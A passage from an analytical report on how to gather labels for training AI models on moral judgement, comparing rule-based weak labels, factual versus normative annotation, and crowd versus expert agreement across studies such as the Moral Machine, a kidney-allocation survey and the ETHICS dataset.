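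The "about 75%" is Steed and Williams's figure for a model by Kim and colleagues (2018), who also worked with Moral Machine data. According to Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Kim and colleagues model each voter separately but assume that voters' priorities come from a common distribution, so everyone's answers help to estimate each person's priorities. Such a model can give two people different answers to the same dilemma, while the random forest gives everyone the same answer. The two figures therefore aren't directly comparable, and at least part of the extra five points probably comes from knowing who is answering.

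Noothigattu and colleagues report a much higher number for the same website, 98.2%, but they measured something else. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters. For each voter they estimated a list of weights, β, one for each feature of an outcome. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is then

P(*x* preferred to *z*) = Φ(βᵀ(*x* − *z*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They averaged all the voters' weights into a single model, and in 98.2% of test dilemmas with two options this average model chose the same outcome as a simulated vote among the individual models. The reference labels came from models rather than people, so the figure shows that averaging lost little. It doesn't show how often the result matches a person's answer.

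The individual models may also be rough, because each voter gave only about 14 comparisons. With simulated voters, Noothigattu and colleagues found that models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter picked the right collective winner 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 did so 92.4% of the time. They expect averaging over a million people to cancel much of the noise, which seems reasonable for random errors.

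### The kidney survey by hand

The kidney survey is small enough to work through every pair, and doing so helps explain why popularity weights raised accuracy from 81.1% to 85.6%. The arithmetic in this subsection is this report's own, not Steed and Williams's.

Three features with two values each give 2³ = 8 patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. A rule applies to a pair only when the two patients differ on its feature. This happens in 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, so each rule covers 57% of the pairs.

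| How the two patients differ | Pairs | Votes | Majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one feature | 12 | 1–0 | 12 |
| On two features, both favouring the same patient | 6 | 2–0 | 6 |
| On two features, each favouring a different patient | 6 | 1–1 | 0 |
| On all three features | 4 | 3–0 once, 2–1 three times | 4 |
| **Total** | **28** | | **22** |

The Borda weights change the result only for the six tied pairs, where the rule with the larger weight now decides. Age has the largest weight (3.42), followed by drinking (2.71) and other health problems (2.10). The weights can't overturn a majority, because any two rules together outweigh the third. Even age loses to the other two by 3.42 to 4.81. The entire gain from weighting the rules by popularity must therefore come from the six tied pairs.

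The generative model can't break these ties. Any two rules both vote on eight pairs and agree on exactly four. This agreement rate of one half makes every product *a*₁*a*₂ zero, so the formula for *a*₁ becomes zero divided by zero. A random sample of the survey would contain slightly more of some pairs than others, so the model would produce small differences between the rules that were only sampling noise.

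Freedman and colleagues' fitted scores give an estimate of how much the ties are worth. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which each profile *i* has a score *p*ᵢ and

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

According to these scores, the weighted vote matches the majority's choice on all six ties. About 60% of respondents would choose a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker with the same health. About 76–77% would put youth above freedom from skin cancer, and 68–70% would put light drinking above freedom from skin cancer. The rules would match an estimated 80.7% of all answers if coin flips settled the six ties, and 84.6% if popularity settled them. The estimated gain of 3.9 points is close to the 4.5 points that Steed and Williams measured, as is the 80.7% to their 81.1% for the unweighted rules.

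The popularity rankings probably helped because they gave the rules an order of priority, which could not be learned from the votes alone. A single labelling function that checks age first, then drinking, then other health problems, much as the respondent quoted earlier in this report described, would give the same answer as the weighted vote on 27 of the 28 pairs. The exception is the choice between the 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission and the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. By the same estimate, this single ranked rule would match 83.4% of answers, a higher share than a vote among three unranked rules would match.

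The generative model would probably fail outside this survey too. If two rules with accuracies of 83.2% and 78.8% made mistakes independently, they would agree about 69% of the time. These two agree half the time because the survey's designers combined every age with every drinking habit. Among real patients, the younger ones might drink less. The two rules would then agree more often, and the model would tend to rate both as more accurate, whether or not anyone thought age or drinking should matter.

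Generative models suit rules that are separate ways of detecting the same fact. In an example from Boecking and colleagues, a rule assigns a message to a discussion group about space if it contains the word "launch", and it is right about 70% of the time. If a second rule looks for "orbit" and usually agrees, both are probably detecting messages about space. But "choose the younger patient" and "choose the patient who drinks less" express competing priorities, so their agreement is weak evidence that either one matches people's judgments. A developer who merges moral rules should ask people how to rank them.

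### Is 86% the highest possible score?

The weighted rules scored 85.6%, direct labels 86.0%, and Freedman and colleagues' method 85.8%. The scores are so close that all three methods may have reached the limit set by how much the survey's respondents agree with one another.

Calculating the ceiling exactly requires the share of respondents who gave the majority answer on each of the 28 pairs. Freedman and colleagues' summary of responses instead gives how often each profile won, averaged over its seven opponents. Their fitted scores imply a ceiling of 84.6%, which must be a little low because the trained classifier scored 86.0%.

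The survey's design gives a better estimate of the ceiling, which is the average majority share. All 289 people answered the same 28 questions. In ten-fold cross-validation, a classifier trains on nine tenths of the answers and predicts the rest, so it has about 260 training answers for each question. That is enough to identify the majority answer even on the most evenly split questions, which divide about 60 to 40. A random forest can memorise the majority answers to 28 questions, so its 86.0% accuracy should be almost exactly the ceiling.

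If we add up the weighted rules in each profile's favour, the eight profiles rank in the same order as under Freedman and colleagues' scores, so the two methods give the same answer to all 28 questions. The 0.2-point difference between them presumably comes from different samples of test answers.

The kidney test could not show an advantage for direct labels, because three rules and their order of priority were enough to reproduce the majority's answers. A model that gives everyone the same answer could not have done better, however many direct labels it had. The Moral Machine has far more possible dilemmas, and there the rules scored three points lower than direct labels.

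A model would need information about the person answering to do better than 86%. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same answers and noted that they varied greatly between respondents. She estimated a distribution of priorities across the population instead of one set of scores. Each time a new patient and donor enter her simulated kidney exchange, the program draws a set of priorities from that distribution and uses it to rank possible recipients. Even a personalised model could not predict some of the remaining 14%, because people answer the same question differently on different days. Boerstler and colleagues found that models trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions.

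### How much labelling did the rules need?

Steed and Williams describe their method as requiring "little to no manual labeling", but their experiments needed quite a lot, because people's choices helped produce the rules.

The Moral Machine rules depended on direct labels at two stages. Awad and colleagues, who ran the website, had estimated from millions of votes which preferences were statistically significant. Steed and Williams wrote a rule for each one, assuming that respondents would have named the same rules if asked. They then debugged the rules on held-out labelled responses, which by their description came from the test set. They tested the final models on a separate set of 106,105 dilemmas.

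How much this matters depends on how many labels the rules needed. If 60% of people hold a preference, the majority of 101 random answers will match it about 98% of the time. Roughly 1,600 answers to well-chosen dilemmas would therefore be enough to find the direction of nearly all 16 rules, whereas the supervised classifier had 424,419 training examples. Weaker preferences would take more answers to detect, but they also matter less to accuracy. So the rules probably needed few labels, though not none. It would be useful to see how well a supervised classifier does with the same 1,600 answers. A later section takes up this comparison between weak labels and a few clean ones.

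The kidney rules seem more independent of the labels, since respondents stated them in their own words. But the same survey also asked each respondent for 28 choices, so some may have had no rule beforehand and only described a pattern in the choices they had just made. Steed and Williams also had to read each explanation and code it as a ranking by hand. They left out 35 of the 289 respondents because they gave no strategy or gave one that fitted none of the listed rules. Coding about 250 explanations is still much less work than collecting 8,092 choices.

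A fair test would collect rules from people who make no choices themselves and compare the resulting labels with the choices of another group. The closest precedent Steed and Williams cite is a two-day bioinformatics workshop where experts with coding experience each wrote a few labelling functions. The resulting models were more accurate than hand labels from Mechanical Turk workers.

Experts could also judge rules that a computer proposes. Boecking and colleagues tested this with real users on text classification. After users had judged 200 proposed rules, the resulting classifier did as well as one that needed at least three times as many judgments of individual texts. Judging a rule also took less time than judging a text. The approach relies on templates, such as "contains the word ___", that a computer can fill in to generate thousands of candidate rules. Templates for moral considerations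 are harder to imagine, though one could start with "prefer the patient with more ___".

### Thresholds, exceptions and second thoughts

The kidney survey gave every feature only two values, so participants didn't have to decide whether a 45-year-old is young or how many drinks are too many. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports 20 interviews about patients with more realistic features, such as years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained and number of dependents. The interviewers showed each participant three pairs of patients and asked them to choose one patient from each pair and explain why.

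Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5–10 years on average. One participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because the difference in life expectancy was much larger. Two said that dependents matter only when the dependents or the patient are young.

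These answers are hard to capture with linear models, which give each feature a fixed weight and add up the results. They are easier to capture with labelling functions. A developer can write "choose the patient who has waited longer, but abstain unless the waits differ by more than two years" in a few lines of code, or make a rule about dependents apply only to young patients. The interviewers object that covering every moral situation might take an infeasible number of rules, and that the rules would have to differ from person to person. This objection is strongest for a model of individuals. A developer who wants only the majority's answer can leave out the rarer rules with little loss of accuracy, except on close dilemmas.

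In one pair from the interviews, Patient A would gain 10 years of life and had a dependent, while Patient B would gain 20 years and had none. Participants were closely divided, with 12 of the 20 choosing A. One participant decided by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list, and they chose different patients. Each rule predicts the answer of the participant who used it, but the two rules would cancel out in a merged vote.

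Rules are also hard to get from people. The interviewers showed participants five decision strategies and asked how well each described their own. Many picked "assign weights to the features and add them up" as the best description, but when questioned further, they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Others described the policy they would recommend to a hospital instead of what they had just done. The interviewers learned more from the reasons participants gave for particular choices. One participant said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then used them in the second comparison as a sign of quality of life. A rule collected at the start of that interview would have mislabelled the comparison.

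The first step of Steed and Williams's procedure seems to work best when people have real cases in front of them, but then the developer is collecting direct labels anyway. Interviews are also expensive. Twenty interviews at a minimum of $20 each cost at least $400 in payments to participants, while Freedman and colleagues paid $289 for all 8,092 choices in the kidney survey. Simple rules are cheap to collect, but a developer who wants the thresholds and exceptions may spend less by collecting more choices and using a flexible model to infer them.

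### When the rule is the standard

Steed and Williams judge rules by how well they predict people's choices. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead use labels based on rules as the ground truth and human judgments as the training signal, which makes the human judgments the weak labels. They wrote a codebook for 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car can't avoid a collision and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The codebook's "utilitarian" label is whichever action hits the fewest pedestrians, and its "Kantian" label is always to stay on course.

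Two students with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the students' preferences. At the same time, they trained a driving program on a reward that gave 70% of the weight to the reward model and 30% to built-in safety constraints. The program matched the utilitarian label in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Always swerving left would have matched the label in 50% of the full set of 200 scenarios. When the researchers removed the students' judgments and trained the program directly on a reward from the simulated environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

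Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the students rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the program learned this preference. The claim about the students is plausible, and the warning about using human feedback to teach a fixed theory is sound. But the claim about the program doesn't fit its errors very well. It swerved right but never left, and a preference for self-sacrifice or staying on course wouldn't explain that difference unless the scenarios themselves treated left and right differently. The researchers also report that the learned model's reward levelled off while the true utilitarian score kept falling, a sign that the model had overfitted to a small amount of noisy feedback. Two raters aren't enough to separate a shared moral preference from personal quirks or a training failure.

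The 90.3% isn't directly comparable with the 42.5%, because it is a peak during training and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that percentage. It also measures agreement between a program trained to save pedestrians and a rule about saving pedestrians, which is useful for checking that the training works but can't show that people would accept the program's choices. The Kantian result is even less informative, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, since a program that ignores the scenario and always stays on course scores 100%.

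A developer who wants the rule as the standard may not need to train a model. Each scenario's description already includes the number of pedestrians in each direction, so a program can find the utilitarian answer by comparing three numbers. Training becomes useful when the rule depends on facts the program has to infer, such as how many people are in a photograph or whether a written comment contains a threat.

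## Can factual labels and a rule replace a direct judgment?

Suppose a forum bans threats and obscene language. To find comments that break the ban, a developer could show people the ban and a comment and ask whether the comment breaks it. Or the developer could ask only whether the comment contains a threat and whether it contains obscene language, and have a computer mark it as a violation if either answer is yes.

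Factual questions are attractive because, if the forum changes its rules, the developer can keep the old answers and change only the computer's last step. The answers may also already exist in a public dataset built for another purpose, and they look more objective than verdicts. Some recent systems use a model instead of people to answer the questions. *SCOPE* (2026) describes one that splits a written policy into simple questions and combines the answers with Python code, and *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) breaks safety rules into separate checks on a photograph.

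Replacing a direct judgment with factual labels and a rule assumes that people who knew the rule would reach the same verdict as the computer. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption and found that people were more lenient.

### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four codes modelled on real ones. Each lists three features, and an object breaks the code if it has any of them.

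| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations from factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school) | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15–20 points |
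| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers labelled each one under each condition, which gave 40,000 judgments per condition. None of the 3,373 workers labelled items for the same code under more than one condition.

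Workers in the factual condition said whether each feature was present without seeing the code, and a computer applied the code to each person's answers. Workers in the direct condition read the code, said whether the object broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Balagopalan and colleagues call the results of the factual condition descriptive labels and those of the direct condition normative labels.

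People in the direct condition found fewer violations under all four codes and reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Some of the difference in reported features may come from the wording, since someone who has already found one reason to reject a meal may not bother to mark another.

The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. These averages ignore the direction of the difference, so they include a good deal of chance variation. Two random groups of 20 people from the same population would differ by about 13 points on an object that splits opinion evenly, and by about 8 on one that splits it 90 to 10. The figures in the table are a better guide to the size of the effect because they keep the direction, so chance differences mostly cancel out.

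The researchers also tested each object separately. The two conditions gave significantly different labels on 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, with clothing and pets in between. A test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of objects even when the conditions don't differ, so chance alone could explain the figure for comments, but the figure for meals is far too high for that. It rose to 63% for contentious meals, those on which at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed with the rest.

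### A borderline photograph

Suppose a photograph shows someone in a skirt that ends just above the knee and a shirt with a small logo. This example uses invented numbers.

| | Factual condition | Direct condition |
|---|---|---|
| Short shorts or skirt | 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| High skin exposure | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Text, graphics or images | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| **Violation** | **12 of 20** | **7 of 20** |

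In the factual condition, nine of the 20 people call the skirt short. Of the other 11, one reports high skin exposure and two report graphics, so the computer records 12 violations. In the direct condition, only seven people say the outfit breaks the code. A developer who keeps the majority label would therefore reject the outfit using the factual labels and accept it using the direct ones.

Part of this gap comes from how the answers are combined. Balagopalan and colleagues applied the code to each person's answers, and a yes to any of the three questions counted as a violation. If the developer had instead taken the majority answer on each feature before applying the code, the outfit would have passed, because no single feature got a majority of yes answers in the factual condition. If workers wrongly say yes to each question 5% of the time, independently, 14% of their judgments of a faultless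 outfit will be violations. With ten banned features, 40% would be.

This can't easily explain why people also reported the individual features more often. But a developer who combines many factual answers with "or" can expect false violations to accumulate even if annotators judge each feature identically under both conditions.

### What the checks rule out

People who judge a dress code know that the clothes are for an office or school, while people asked about skin exposure might picture a night out. To test whether this context mattered, the researchers added a third condition, called descriptive-with-context. Workers read what the features were for, such as deciding whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", and then answered the factual questions. Their labels still differed significantly from the direct labels on up to half of the contentious objects. For meals and pets, the added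 context did not significantly change the factual labels.

Missing context therefore doesn't explain the gap. But the workers in this condition still hadn't seen the code, and nobody asked them for a verdict, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these two differences explains the leniency.

The answers did not change significantly when the researchers asked whether objects complied with the code instead of whether they violated it, which suggests that a dislike of the word "violation" does not explain the answers.

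The order of the questions could also matter. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an experiment by Simon and Mahan in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act. Other studies of legal reasoning found that people adjust their view of the facts to fit an emerging verdict. In the direct condition, however, workers gave similar verdicts whether they marked the features before or after judging. The checks on wording and order used only a subsample of the objects, so they can rule out a large effect more confidently than a small one.

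### What the models learned

The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them on direct labels for new objects. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. Under all four codes, models trained on factual labels were less accurate than those trained on direct labels and wrongly predicted violations more often. For comments, the results varied a lot between training runs, and some of the differences in accuracy were not significant on a paired test.

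Switching from direct to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the data. Each model trained on about 24,000 labels, so that many factual labels were about as useful as 1,200 to 12,000 direct ones. The error from factual labels is systematic, so collecting more of them wouldn't fix it.

The factual labels weren't much cheaper. The researchers paid about $23,800 for 480,000 judgments across the three conditions, or five cents each. They paid slightly more for direct judgments because those took longer. The factual method saves a lot of money only when someone else has already collected the labels.

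For comments, switching to direct labels raised accuracy more than using a larger model. Replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT while keeping the factual labels raised accuracy by 2.12 percentage points. Keeping ALBERT and switching to direct labels raised it by 5.54 points. For contentious comments, the gains were 0.96 points from the larger model and 6.42 points from direct labels.

This comparison is suggestive at best. Balagopalan and colleagues note that the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and that the ranking of BERT and ALBERT depended on the random starting point. The evidence that factual labels produce too many violations is much stronger than the evidence that labels matter more than model size.

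### Why were people more lenient?

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. A mistake about a fact only misdescribes the world, but a mistaken verdict may punish an innocent person. In terms of costs, someone who wants to minimise expected harm should report a violation only when

*p* > *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂),

where *p* is the probability that the object has a banned feature, *c*₁ is the cost of a false accusation and *c*₂ is the cost of missing a real violation. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 1/2. If a false accusation is twice as bad, it rises to 2/3. A person who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short would then call it short but not call it a violation.

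The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the pattern across the four codes very well. The clothing photographs show a person who might get into trouble, and each comment has an author, but a plate of food has nobody to accuse. Yet the gap was smaller for clothing and comments than for meals and dogs. "Large" and "a full serving" may be vaguer than "obscene", which would leave more room for leniency. Balagopalan says in *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, that the team didn't explicitly test why the gap occurs.

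People may also think the rule is too strict. The meal code rejects anything with less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables, which would exclude a plain bowl of pasta. Some workers probably decided that pasta was fit for a school despite the code. Similarly, in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), four annotators had a full written definition of non-violent crime, but three of them failed to flag a conversation that met it, apparently because they felt that piracy isn't really a crime.

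If a school or platform wants its policy enforced to the letter, lenient verdicts like these are mistakes, and correct answers to the factual questions would make better labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues lean towards direct judgments. They point out that courts don't usually ask juries to report their findings of fact before giving a verdict, and that US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes up the reasons. They also argue that sticking to facts doesn't remove bias. For example, programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend may learn from rearrest records, which can be biased.

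### The case for factual questions

The best evidence for the factual method comes from law. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, asked German prosecutors which of 156 made-up posts were punishable as incitement to hatred. One set of laypeople read the statute and gave direct verdicts. Another answered a series of simpler questions, such as whether a post referred to a group defined by religion or nationality and whether it incited violence, and a decision tree turned their answers into a verdict. Laypeople who gave direct verdicts agreed very little with one another, while those who answered the questions agreed more, both with one another and with the prosecutors.

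This doesn't contradict the experiment with the four codes, because the reference labels differ. Balagopalan and colleagues wanted to predict the verdicts of ordinary people who had read a simple rule, while Zufall and colleagues wanted ordinary people to reproduce experts' verdicts under a difficult rule.

Consistent answers to the questions don't guarantee a consistent verdict, though. Zufall and colleagues also built a dataset of about 1,000 posts. Two laypeople answered the questions, and a lawyer did so for 101 of the posts. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.52–0.70 on whether a post mentioned a relevant group and on whether it contained relevant conduct, but only 0.33–0.43 on the resulting verdict.

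They then trained one model to predict the verdict and others to answer the questions. The F1 score, which averages the share of flagged posts that are punishable with the share of punishable posts that get flagged, was 0.39 for the direct model and 0.42 for the models that answered questions. With only 40 punishable posts, that difference is tiny. The errors differed more. The published rates imply that the direct model flagged about 16 posts, 5 of them wrongly, while the models that answered questions flagged about 42, 25 wrongly. The reference verdicts came from the decision tree, so this test can't show which approach would match prosecutors better.

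Researchers also turn to factual questions when a label's boundaries are unclear. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), three readers disagreed about how to label court rulings and parliamentary texts. The researchers replaced each direct label with questions a reader could check against the text, such as whether a ruling identifies counsel's statement as wrong, and derived the label from the answers by a fixed rule. This seems sensible when the label only summarizes the answers and nobody's view of the overall verdict matters.

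### Detailed guidelines as an alternative

Direct judgments can be consistent too. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims that a dataset's creators might have. Descriptive annotation collects annotators' own beliefs, so disagreement is useful information. Prescriptive annotation asks everyone to apply one belief set out in the guidelines, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work.

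In an experiment to illustrate the difference, three groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators, corrected for chance. Giving annotators a short definition did no better than asking for their personal feelings, and the two groups' disagreements did not differ systematically. People given little guidance seem to fall back on their own views.

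"Descriptive" means different things in the two papers. Röttger and colleagues use it for a label that gives a personal opinion. Balagopalan and colleagues use it for a judgment about a feature, made without deciding whether anything broke a rule. They argue that both paradigms in the Twitter experiment are descriptive in their sense, because annotators judged whether posts were hateful, not whether anyone had violated a policy.

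That distinction seems slight, because deciding whether a post meets detailed criteria is nearly the same task as deciding whether a comment breaks a forum's code. If the two tasks are alike, the short codes may have contributed to the leniency by leaving people room to use their own standards. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would be easy to give one group a dress code that uses the phrase "short skirt" and another group one that gives a length in centimetres.

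Direct labels can also include the reasons for a verdict. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item. Workers in the direct condition for the four codes already did something similar when they gave a verdict and then marked the features behind it. A developer who collects labels this way can check which part of the code produced each verdict.

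### How far does the result extend?

No later study seems to have repeated the four-code experiment with people, and the closest recent test uses models. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compared two ways for a model to detect hate speech. The model either gave a verdict directly or answered questions, such as whether a text is abusive and whether it targets people for their identity, and a fixed rule combined the answers. Across 30 comparisons on three datasets, the question method improved the score significantly in 6 and lowered it in 11. On a fourth dataset, it lowered the score in 3 of 10 comparisons and never improved it.

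The direction of the errors depended partly on the rule. Most of these rules joined the questions with "and", so one wrong "no" could clear a hateful text. On the fourth dataset, the share of hateful texts that a model called Decider caught fell from 76% to 17%. A different model had labelled nearly every comment in one dataset as hateful, and the same kind of rule removed 1,255 false alarms. But two commercial language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, wrongly flagged a larger share of texts when they answered the questions, even when the rule joined them with "and". Paschalides and colleagues had no human labels for the individual questions, so they couldn't tell which of the models' answers were wrong.

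*The Culture Within* (2026) reports another case of models being stricter than people. Two language models and three human annotators judged whether responses fitted a documented cultural norm. One model was stricter in 13 of its 15 disagreements with the annotators, and the other in 12 of 14. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of factual labels, so it shows only that the harshness isn't unique to models trained on them.

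The original experiment was limited to workers from one crowd platform who lived in the United States or Canada. MIT News reports that the researchers want to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers, who may be more used to separating facts from verdicts. The researchers also chose objects that arguably had at least one banned feature. An ordinary stream of comments would contain far more clear cases, so the average gap would probably be smaller.

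Breaking a code is also much narrower than acting wrongly. Each of the four codes based the verdict entirely on three listed features, so a computer could apply it. Morality has no agreed list of such features. An annotator can say that a story contains a lie, but by the rule "if there is a lie, the act is wrong", lying to keep a surprise party secret would be wrong. The developer would have to add an exception for harmless lies and then ask annotators whether the lie was harmless, which is close to asking for the verdict.

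## How far do crowd labels agree with expert labels?

A developer who needs to collect moral verdicts directly from people must choose whom to ask. Online workers charge a few cents per answer, and ethicists charge far more. Ethicists are worth the extra money only if their answers would be different and better. ETHICS, the collection of moral scenarios by Hendrycks and colleagues, offers a partial test because two philosophers relabelled some of its crowd-labelled scenarios.

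### How ETHICS got its labels

Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test wrote most of the scenarios in ETHICS. For the part on everyday morality, a worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and a similarly worded one in which the narrator doesn't. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those on which too few workers agreed. The threshold for agreement varied between parts of the dataset.

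| Part of ETHICS | Question | Who checked | Kept if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Is this a reasonable ground for unequal treatment, or a reasonable claim about what someone deserves? | 5 workers | At least 4 agreed |
| Duties (deontology) | Is this excuse, or this supposed duty of a role, reasonable? | 5 workers | At least 4 agreed |
| Everyday morality, short | Was the narrator clearly in the wrong? | 5 workers | At least 4 agreed |
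| Everyday morality, long | Was the poster in the wrong? | Reddit users | At least 100 votes, 95% for one verdict |
| Virtues | Does the character show this trait? | 3 workers | All 3 agreed |
| Well-being (utilitarianism) | Which scenario is more pleasant? | 7 workers | A majority agreed with the ranking |

The long scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues counted the upvotes on each comment that gave a clear verdict as votes for that verdict. A single popular comment could therefore supply most of the 100 votes, and the people who upvoted it had read its verdict first. This makes 95% agreement on the forum weaker evidence of consensus than 95% agreement among workers who answered separately.

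The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, and removed highly political or sexual posts from the Reddit scenarios. This filtering suits their purpose because they wanted clear cases, but it also affects every later comparison between the crowd's labels and anyone else's.

### What the filter does to agreement

Discarding disputed scenarios raises agreement partly because the remaining scenarios are clearer. It also keeps scenarios on which the checkers agreed by chance, which makes the remaining labels look more reliable than they are.

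Suppose workers write 1,000 scenarios. On 700 of them, 95% of all workers would give the same answer. The other 300 are contested, and workers would split 60 to 40. Five workers check each scenario. If at least four give the same answer, the developer keeps the scenario and uses that answer as its label.

| | Clear scenarios | Contested scenarios | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
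| Kept | 684 | 127 | 811 |
| Agreement among the five checkers on kept scenarios | 96% | 84% | 94% |
| How often a new worker would match the label | 95% | 56% | 89% |

If the developer kept every scenario and used the majority label, a new worker would agree with it about 83% of the time. The filter raises this to 89%, but an estimate based on the checkers' own answers would be 94%. About 26 of the 127 contested scenarios that pass the filter have a label that most workers would reject. The developer has to ask new people to find out how reliable the filtered labels are.

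Two groups of new annotators have labelled parts of ETHICS. The annotators recruited by Machidon and colleagues agreed with one another on 88.1% of verdicts. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India label each short scenario about everyday morality in the test set, and the majority label matched the original 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than different values. The two results are compatible, because a majority of ten should match more often than one person. Neither result shows how people would judge the scenarios that Hendrycks and colleagues discarded.

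The filter is weakest for well-being. If opinion on a pair of scenarios is evenly divided, the pair will pass half the time, because only four of seven workers need to side with the original ranking. In the parts with five checkers, an evenly divided scenario would pass at most 38% of the time. We should therefore expect more doubtful labels among the well-being pairs, and this is the part for which the philosophers reported how often they disagreed with the crowd.

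### Two philosophers relabel ETHICS

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, drew 100 random items from each of the three parts named after moral theories: duties, well-being and virtues. Both trained as academic philosophers, and they describe their labels as more "expert" than the crowd's. The table shows the four rates they report, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample size.

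| Finding | Share of 100 items | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being pairs where their label differs from the crowd's | 19% | 12–28% |
| Well-being pairs that need more context | 17% | 10–26% |
| Duty items that need more context | 8% | 4–15% |
| Duty items that require no ethical reasoning | 18% | 11–27% |

The 19% is weak evidence against the crowd, because the task was to judge which of two scenarios is more pleasant, and training in philosophy doesn't help with that. In one of the dataset's published examples, someone learns that they have cancer either on their birthday or on their wedding day, and the official answer is that the birthday is more pleasant. The instructions told workers to answer from the perspective of a typical person in the United States, so a survey of ordinary Americans would be a more authoritative check on the labels than two philosophers' answers.

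Missing context may also account for part of the disagreement. If answers to the 17 pairs that need more context are effectively random, the philosophers and the crowd would disagree on about eight or nine of them by chance, nearly half of the 19 disagreements. The paper doesn't report how many of those 17 pairs are among the 19. It also doesn't report how often the two philosophers agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether they disagreed with the crowd more than with each other.

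Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's other objections seem stronger, because they concern the questions. They point out that utilitarianism need not be about pleasure. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, is one version of it, and many utilitarians reject it. Similarly, the duty items test whether a model recognises an excuse or an obligation, but every major moral theory can include rules. Theories differ over where the rules come from, which ETHICS doesn't test. A rule utilitarian, for instance, picks the rules with the best consequences. If these objections are right, even a perfectly accurate crowd label would be a weak label for what a utilitarian or a deontologist would say.

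Some duty items require no ethical reasoning, because a model or a worker can answer them by noticing that something is physically impossible. In an invented example, a man who is asked to walk a dog replies that the dog is on the moon. Philosophers and crowds will nearly always agree about such items, so including them raises the agreement rate without showing that the crowd has good moral judgment.

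The complaint about context is harder to assess. Hendrycks and colleagues say that readers should assume ordinary circumstances, so they treat "I broke into a building" as wrong even though the narrator could be a firefighter. Philosophers are practiced at imagining such exceptions, so they may report missing context where most readers would fill it in the same way. But a system that gives moral advice will get questions from people in unusual circumstances, and a model trained on ETHICS has learned to answer without asking about them.

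### Amateurs and activists on the same posts

Hate speech offers a more direct comparison, because experts and crowd workers can label the same posts. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, collected labels for 6,909 Twitter posts from experts, who were feminist and anti-racism activists, and from amateurs, who were workers on the crowd platform CrowdFlower. Both groups labelled each post as racist, sexist, both or neither.

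The amateurs' majority vote labelled 26% of posts racist, sexist or both, compared with 15% for the experts, and used the "racism" label about four times as often. Cohen's kappa between the amateur majority and the experts was only 0.34. Given the label shares, this implies that they agreed on roughly 76% of posts. Labelling every post "neither" would have matched the experts more often, on 84% of posts.

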